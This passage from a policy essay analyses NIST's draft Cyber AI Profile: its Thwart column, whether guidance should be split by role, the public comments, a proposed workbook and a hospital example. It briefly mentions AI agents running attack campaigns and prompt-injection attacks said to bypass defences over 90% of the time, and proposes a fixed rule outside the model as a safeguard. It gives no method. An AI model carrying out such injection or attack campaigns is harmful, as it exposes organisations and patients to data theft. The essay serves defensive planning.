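The Thwart column in the Cyber AI Profile is meant for the hospital's situation, and Megas and colleagues wrote it with a campaign like GTG-1002's in mind. Their introduction to the column describes AI agents that use common security tools to carry out an attack from reconnaissance to data collection, in wording very close to Anthropic's. They also warn that the speed and scale of such attacks make it harder to put countermeasures in place in the usual time.

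The tables are less useful for acting on that warning, because most Thwart cells refer only to standard practices, which the hospital's two IT staff may never have had time to write down.

They could still use the column by going straight to a few rows, such as the one on maintaining software (PR.PS-02). The row on outside providers (DE.CM-06) fits the 2026 evidence, in which one ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a single software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The hospital could list the suppliers that hold patient records or can log in to its network, and find out how to cut each one off.

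The hospital could also use the August guide to work through the rest, since NIST lists Community Profiles among the inputs for a Target Profile. Its staff would then not have to read 106 rows. But where a cell contains only the phrase about standard practices, the model has no specific guidance to use, and the sample prompt for Target Profiles lets it fill such gaps with general best practice. The staff would have to check which recommendations came from NIST and which from the model.

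They would most need a set of time limits, which they could draft themselves from the 2026 reports. A 30-day limit on fixing serious flaws is stricter than the median of 43 days, but too slow for flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. The hospital might allow two days for such flaws on systems connected to the internet, and disconnect any machine it can't repair in time. Three hours would be too long for a stolen administrator account, so the limit might be 30 minutes at any time of day. Two people can't meet that limit on their own, so the hospital would probably have to pay an outside company to watch its network at night and give that company enough access to block accounts. The company would then be one more supplier to monitor under DE.CM-06.

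## The dispute over roles: one profile, several, or one with role-based views

The tables in the Cyber AI Profile don't mark which advice is for which kind of reader, so the county hospital's two computer staff have to find the useful rows themselves. In its essay for the working session of 12 May 2026, NIST reported a significant number of comments asking it to clarify how the profile applies to developers, deployers (roughly, adopters) and users.

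NIST could keep one text for everyone, write a separate profile for each role, or keep one profile and mark which parts apply to each role. Many of the complaints about the draft are arguments for four separate profiles, although the essay mentions no request for them. NIST sometimes writes for a single role. The incident practices NIST published in October are for developers of frontier AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

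### Does every organisation have several roles?

One argument for a single profile is that organisations don't fit neatly into one role. Barbara Cuthill said in NIST's announcement that every organisation will have to deal with all three Focus Areas. That is a good reason to put the guidance for adopters and defenders in one document, but not to add the guidance for developers and penetration testers. The Focus Areas describe purposes rather than roles, and an organisation that is only an adopter and a defender deals with all three if it protects the AI it bought, uses AI to spot intruders and resists attackers who use AI.

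Some organisations do take on those other roles without noticing, like the insurer that fine-tunes a bought model. If NIST published a separate profile for developers, the insurer might never open it, but it could come across the advice on training data in a single profile while looking for something else. The draft by Megas and colleagues loses some of this advantage because it addresses organisations that use AI "regardless of whether the organization builds or purchases AI technologies". The insurer could read the advice without realising that fine-tuning had given it new tasks.

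Even in an organisation with all four roles, there may be nobody who needs all of the guidance. At the insurer, data scientists would fine-tune the model and the security team would deal with intruders. According to NIST slides, the two professions share little training and use different terms. A single profile could help them understand each other, but each would be reading a document partly meant for the other.

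### Are the controls the same?

West and Kotz summarised the views of the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, on NIST's 2025 concept paper. They wrote that there is broad consensus that AI is software, and that many of the framework's approaches to securing software carry over easily to AI. They also expected more organisations to adopt an AI profile if it built on a framework already familiar to them.

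NIST's example controls for predictive AI suggest that developers and adopters largely share the same controls, but that doesn't require a single profile. The Cybersecurity Framework and the SP 800-53 catalogue are already common to everyone, and NIST has used the framework to write profiles for single sectors. It could likewise write one for developers and another for adopters.

The comments on AI agents show that people can agree on a common base and still want more than one document built on it. In March 2026, more than 80 organisations and individuals sent NIST substantive answers to its questions about securing agents. Wallsten and Lam (2026) summarised them in *Securing AI Agent Systems* for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. The most common position, which Amazon and Microsoft shared, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new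 regime.

However, the filers wanted these extensions to be overlays or profiles specifically for agents. Many considered agents different from both ordinary software and chatbots, because agents combine unpredictable reasoning with delegated authority, lasting memory and long series of actions at machine speed. The filings are therefore strong evidence against starting from scratch, but they only weakly support putting everything in one profile. They also provide little evidence about whether to divide the guidance by role, since an agent profile would divide it by technology, as the overlays do.

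### A common vocabulary for contracts and audits

*NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* (Farmer, 2026) describes the profile as a common language for business leaders and technology teams, and as a reference point for what to expect from vendors. For example, a hospital could ask a supplier how it handles ID.RA-07, the row on managing changes, and the supplier, its auditor and its insurer could all look up the same text. According to NIST, participants in the January workshop also hoped for consistent AI terms that would work across industries.

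Separate profiles would use the same row numbers, because these come from the framework, but their names for the roles are more likely to differ. NIST's own documents already do. Its 2024 guidance on secure development divides readers into model producers, system producers and system acquirers, while its May essay divides them into developers, deployers, governance and end users. The firm that wrote the invoice agent is a system producer under the 2024 guidance. Under the essay, it could be a deployer, because NIST's examples of deployers include software developers, or a developer, because the examples of developers include "developers". Four profiles would give NIST more opportunities to define roles inconsistently, unless it settled the definitions first.

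Common terms also don't settle who does the work. If a contract requires both the hospital and its supplier to follow the profile, they can still disagree about who tests the model after an update. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's May workshop on AI incidents stressed the need for clear responsibilities across vendors and their partners.

This matters more if the profile becomes a standard by which others judge an organisation. According to a law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could use the profile as a de facto benchmark. Wallsten and Lam make a similar prediction about NIST's future guidance on agents, and add that government buyers and insurers may copy it into their own requirements.

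If patients sued a hospital after a data leak, their lawyers could cite any row the hospital had skipped. The hospital might have a good answer, for example that only the model's developer could have followed that row. But the hospital would have to show this itself, because the draft doesn't assign the row to anybody. The argument from contracts and audits therefore supports marking the roles as well as using common terms.

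### What separate profiles could improve

Copilot's customers could limit the files it read but couldn't repair its filters. A profile written only for adopters could leave out filter design and list questions to ask suppliers about it. NIST could do much the same in one document by marking each piece of advice with the roles it applies to, as the British code does.

Adopters can also limit some risks that come from the developer's model. Wallsten and Lam report that two filers cited attacks that got past defences against prompt injection and similar tricks more than 90% of the time. Several others argued that an agent needs at least one fixed rule outside the model that holds whatever the model outputs. The invoice company could set such a rule in its own banking software, for example by blocking any payment above £5,000 until a person approves it. Strictly separate profiles might leave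 this out of the adopters' profile because prompt injection looks like the developer's problem.

Developers and defenders also face different attackers. Google has to expect foreign intelligence services to try to steal Gemini, while the county hospital faces mostly criminals. But the differences within a role can be just as large, such as those between Google and a ten-person firm that fine-tunes a public model. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST that assuming everyone has the resources of the largest cloud companies could shut out small developers. According to Wallsten and Lam, ACT was the only filer to raise this directly. A separate profile for developers would make the problem worse if NIST wrote it mainly for companies like Google.

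The same difficulty limits how well separate profiles could show which tasks are urgent. NIST wants to drop the priorities because its readers vary too much for one set of numbers, and developers alone still vary widely. Defenders who don't use AI may be the exception. A short ranked list could suit most of them, since hospitals, shops and town councils all need to repair software that attackers can reach from the internet early on. Early in the project, security chiefs told NIST that they already had a full workload and could benefit from prioritisation.

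Shared text also tends to become vague, as in the draft's row on risk appetite, but the number of audiences is only one cause. Participants in the January workshop asked NIST to avoid guidelines that were too specific, because these would soon be out of date, but they also asked for use cases and illustrative examples. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists both the profile's stability over time and ideas for specific guidance among the main themes. NIST would get the same conflicting requests if it wrote separate profiles.

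Four separate profiles would also take longer to write, since each draft would need its own round of comments. Some tasks would involve two profiles. Telling customers about a flaw, for instance, is the developer's job, but the adopter has to know whom to ask and what to do with the answer. If NIST revised one profile and not the other, their guidance on the task might no longer match.

### What the commenters asked for

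The 1,400 comments on the draft came from only 144 submissions, and more than half were technical points about particular rows. NIST hasn't published how many commenters favoured each way of handling roles. According to its May essay, some wanted the tables to include a field for AI-specific roles and responsibilities. Others wanted the profile to recognise that developers, deployers and other actors "across the value chain" have different responsibilities.

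The Cybersecurity Coalition supported the draft's overall direction, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which runs the group. It asked NIST to explain more clearly how the profile works with the agency's other frameworks, and to say more about governance, the identities of AI agents, and monitoring a system as updates and retraining change it. These additions would make the profile longer for every reader unless NIST also added a way to filter it.

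The Hacking Policy Council, another of the Center's groups, works on independent security testing and flaw reporting. Many of its members test AI systems, so it comes closest to representing authorised offensive users. It asked NIST to keep recognising red teaming, encourage rewards for people who report flaws in AI systems, and emphasise protection for researchers who test with permission and in good faith.

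The council thus wanted the common profile to accommodate testers better. Its requests would help a researcher who reports a flaw, but most concern what the organisation receiving the report should do. The Center's summary does not cover how a testing firm should protect its findings or get access to a restricted model.

It also proposed a division unrelated to roles, in which NIST would distinguish security risks from broader concerns such as bias and invented answers. Its reason was that organisations discover, confirm, fix and disclose the two in different ways. A hospital, whatever its role, would probably send reports of a stolen password and a biased triage model to different people.

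### Two options for naming roles

NIST put two options to its community in May. One was to add a responsibility matrix to the profile's introductory section on its audience. The matrix would show which responsibilities roles share across the three Focus Areas. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), this would establish early whom the profile is for and help with communicating to an organisation's leadership.

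NIST preferred the other option, which was to name the responsible role in the considerations for each task. An organisation could use these entries to draw up its own matrix of who carries out each task, who answers for it, and whom to consult or inform. In its essay, NIST suggests that this could show customers and auditors that "someone is responsible for every cybersecurity activity".

Both options use roles adapted from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework:

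| Role | What it does | Some of NIST's examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Build, select, train and test models | Machine-learning experts, data scientists |
| AI deployers | Put a system into use, check that it works with older systems and follows regulations, and evaluate the user experience | System integrators, software developers, operators, end users |
| AI governance | Holds legal, financial and management responsibility | Senior leadership, the board of directors |
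| End users | Use the system for specific purposes within the organisation's rules | Individuals and groups, from experts to beginners |

NIST had doubts about its preferred option. Job titles and duties vary so much that assigning a role to every Subcategory could add needless complexity and make the profile look more rigid than it is. One person might have all four roles in a ten-person firm, while a bank might divide one role among three committees. The concern is fair, but NIST could reduce it by describing the roles as suggestions, as it already does with the considerations.

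A larger problem is that these roles describe people inside an organisation, whereas some commenters had asked about the different organisations in a supply chain. If NIST marked the row on stored data "AI developers", a hospital with no data scientists couldn't tell from the label whether the row was its supplier's job or whether it had to hire somebody.

In May, NIST asked how responsibility should be divided across the supply chain and whether other parties share it. But the agency preferred to cover the AI supply chain in a separate section, possibly an appendix. If the division of work between supplier and customer is described there, an adopter will have to consult two parts of the profile to find out who does what.

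The list also has an overlap and some gaps. End users appear both as a separate role and as an example of deployers. Testers could perhaps count as "evaluators", another of NIST's examples of deployers, but a penetration tester who attacks an ordinary network isn't deploying AI. The four roles also don't suit most of the work under Thwart, such as that of the network administrators and help-desk staff who repair software and answer suspicious phone calls at a hospital without AI.

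One of NIST's open questions is whether to add AI responsibilities to existing jobs instead of naming AI-specific roles. Using existing jobs would work better for Thwart, because the profile could then name the help desk. AI-specific roles are clearer for training a model, so NIST may need both.

### The workbook

The draft is a PDF whose tables show the three Focus Areas side by side. Megas and colleagues asked reviewers how useful this layout was and whether separating the Focus Areas would help. Commenters wanted to sort, filter and hide parts of the tables, and to load them into other software, including language models. NIST now proposes to publish an Excel workbook with the PDF of the final version.

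It considered five layouts. The simplest would copy the PDF's tables unchanged, but they would be hard to sort because priorities, advice and references would stay mixed in the same cells. Giving each Focus Area its own sheet would suit readers who need only one, but would make it harder to compare two. A single sheet with a column for each type of information would allow comparison, though most people would have to scroll sideways. Using extra rows instead of columns would avoid the scrolling but make the sheet harder to filter and export.

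NIST prefers to combine the second and third layouts. The workbook would have one sheet with everything, plus separate sheets for the general considerations and for each Focus Area. In the comparison NIST showed in May, only this layout met all five of its criteria, which included filtering and viewing the Focus Areas both together and separately.

A defender without AI would gain the most from separate sheets. The county hospital could read only the Thwart sheet, the general considerations and the cells that refer to Defend. A developer and an adopter would gain less because both would find the same advice on the Secure sheet, including some that only one of them can follow. The sheets divide the guidance by purpose, and would still do so under either option for naming roles.

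The two proposals could be combined. If NIST names roles row by row and gives each type of information its own column, it could also add a column for roles. An adopter could then filter the Secure sheet for its own tasks, while its security chief kept the combined sheet. This would be a single profile with role-based views, with only one text for NIST to maintain. NIST's essay doesn't propose such a column, although some commenters had asked for a separate field.

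Filtering by role could also hide rows that an organisation needs. The insurer that doesn't know it has become a developer would choose the adopters' view and not see the rows on training data. NIST could reduce this risk by starting the workbook with a few plain questions, such as whether the organisation has changed a model or trained it on its own data.

Until NIST publishes a new draft, the roles and the workbook both remain proposals.

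### One hospital group under three designs

An organisation larger than the county hospital can show how much the choice matters. Suppose a group of five hospitals buys an AI assistant that summarises patient records. Its data scientists also fine-tune an open-weight model on past cases to help nurses decide which emergency patients to see first. The group hires a testing firm that has access to a restricted model. Callers use a senior doctor's cloned voice to ask the group's help desk for a new password.

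The group is therefore an adopter, a developer, the client of an offensive user and a defender.

| Task | One profile, as drafted | A separate profile for each role | One profile with role-based views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record assistant | The Secure column, without a division between the group and its supplier | The adopters' profile, with limits to set and questions for the supplier | Secure rows marked for adopters |
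| Triage model | The same Secure column | The developers' profile, including parts meant for much larger companies | Secure rows marked for developers |
| Penetration test | Scattered advice on testing its own systems | A profile for offensive users, written mainly for the testing firm | Little, unless NIST adds testers and their clients |
| Cloned-voice calls | The Thwart column, where most cells refer to standard practices | The defenders' profile, perhaps with a short ranked list | Thwart rows marked for the help desk, if NIST includes existing jobs |

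The current draft gives the group's security chief everything in one place. She can see, for instance, that PR.AA-05 covers the permissions of both the assistant and the triage model, and write one access policy for both. But she has to sort the Secure column herself. The data scientists would find no reminder in the row on stored data to guard the triage model's weights, and the help desk needs only two or three of the 106 rows.

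With separate profiles, the security chief could send each team a shorter document. The data scientists would get advice on weights and training data, and the help desk would get advice to call the doctor back on a known number. This works well as long as each problem stays with one team.

A single attack may fall under several profiles. A caller who gets the doctor's password could log in as her, ask the assistant for hundreds of patients' records, and use her access to reach the data the group uses to train its triage model. The defenders' profile would cover the telephone call, the adopters' profile the assistant's permissions, and the developers' profile the training data. Each team could follow its own profile and still not know that one stolen password gives access to all three systems, so somebody would have to combine the profiles.

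Role-based views would let the teams work from short lists while the security chief traced the whole attack in the combined sheet. For this hospital group, that is probably the best of the three designs. But it depends on labels that distinguish the group from its suppliers, which NIST's proposed roles don't do. If the rows on the assistant were labeled only "AI deployers", the group's own IT staff and the supplier's installation team could each assume that the other had restricted the assistant's access to patient records.

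The choice of design would affect the controls less. Whichever design NIST chose, the group could use the generative overlay for the assistant and the predictive overlay for the triage model, once NIST publishes them.

The penetration test would need separate arrangements in any case. The group has to authorise the test in writing and specify which systems the firm may attack, so that nobody tests the triage model while nurses are relying on it. It also has to agree where the firm will keep its list of weaknesses and whether the restricted model's supplier may store a copy. A profile for offensive users could cover these points for both the group and the firm, but NIST hasn't proposed one.
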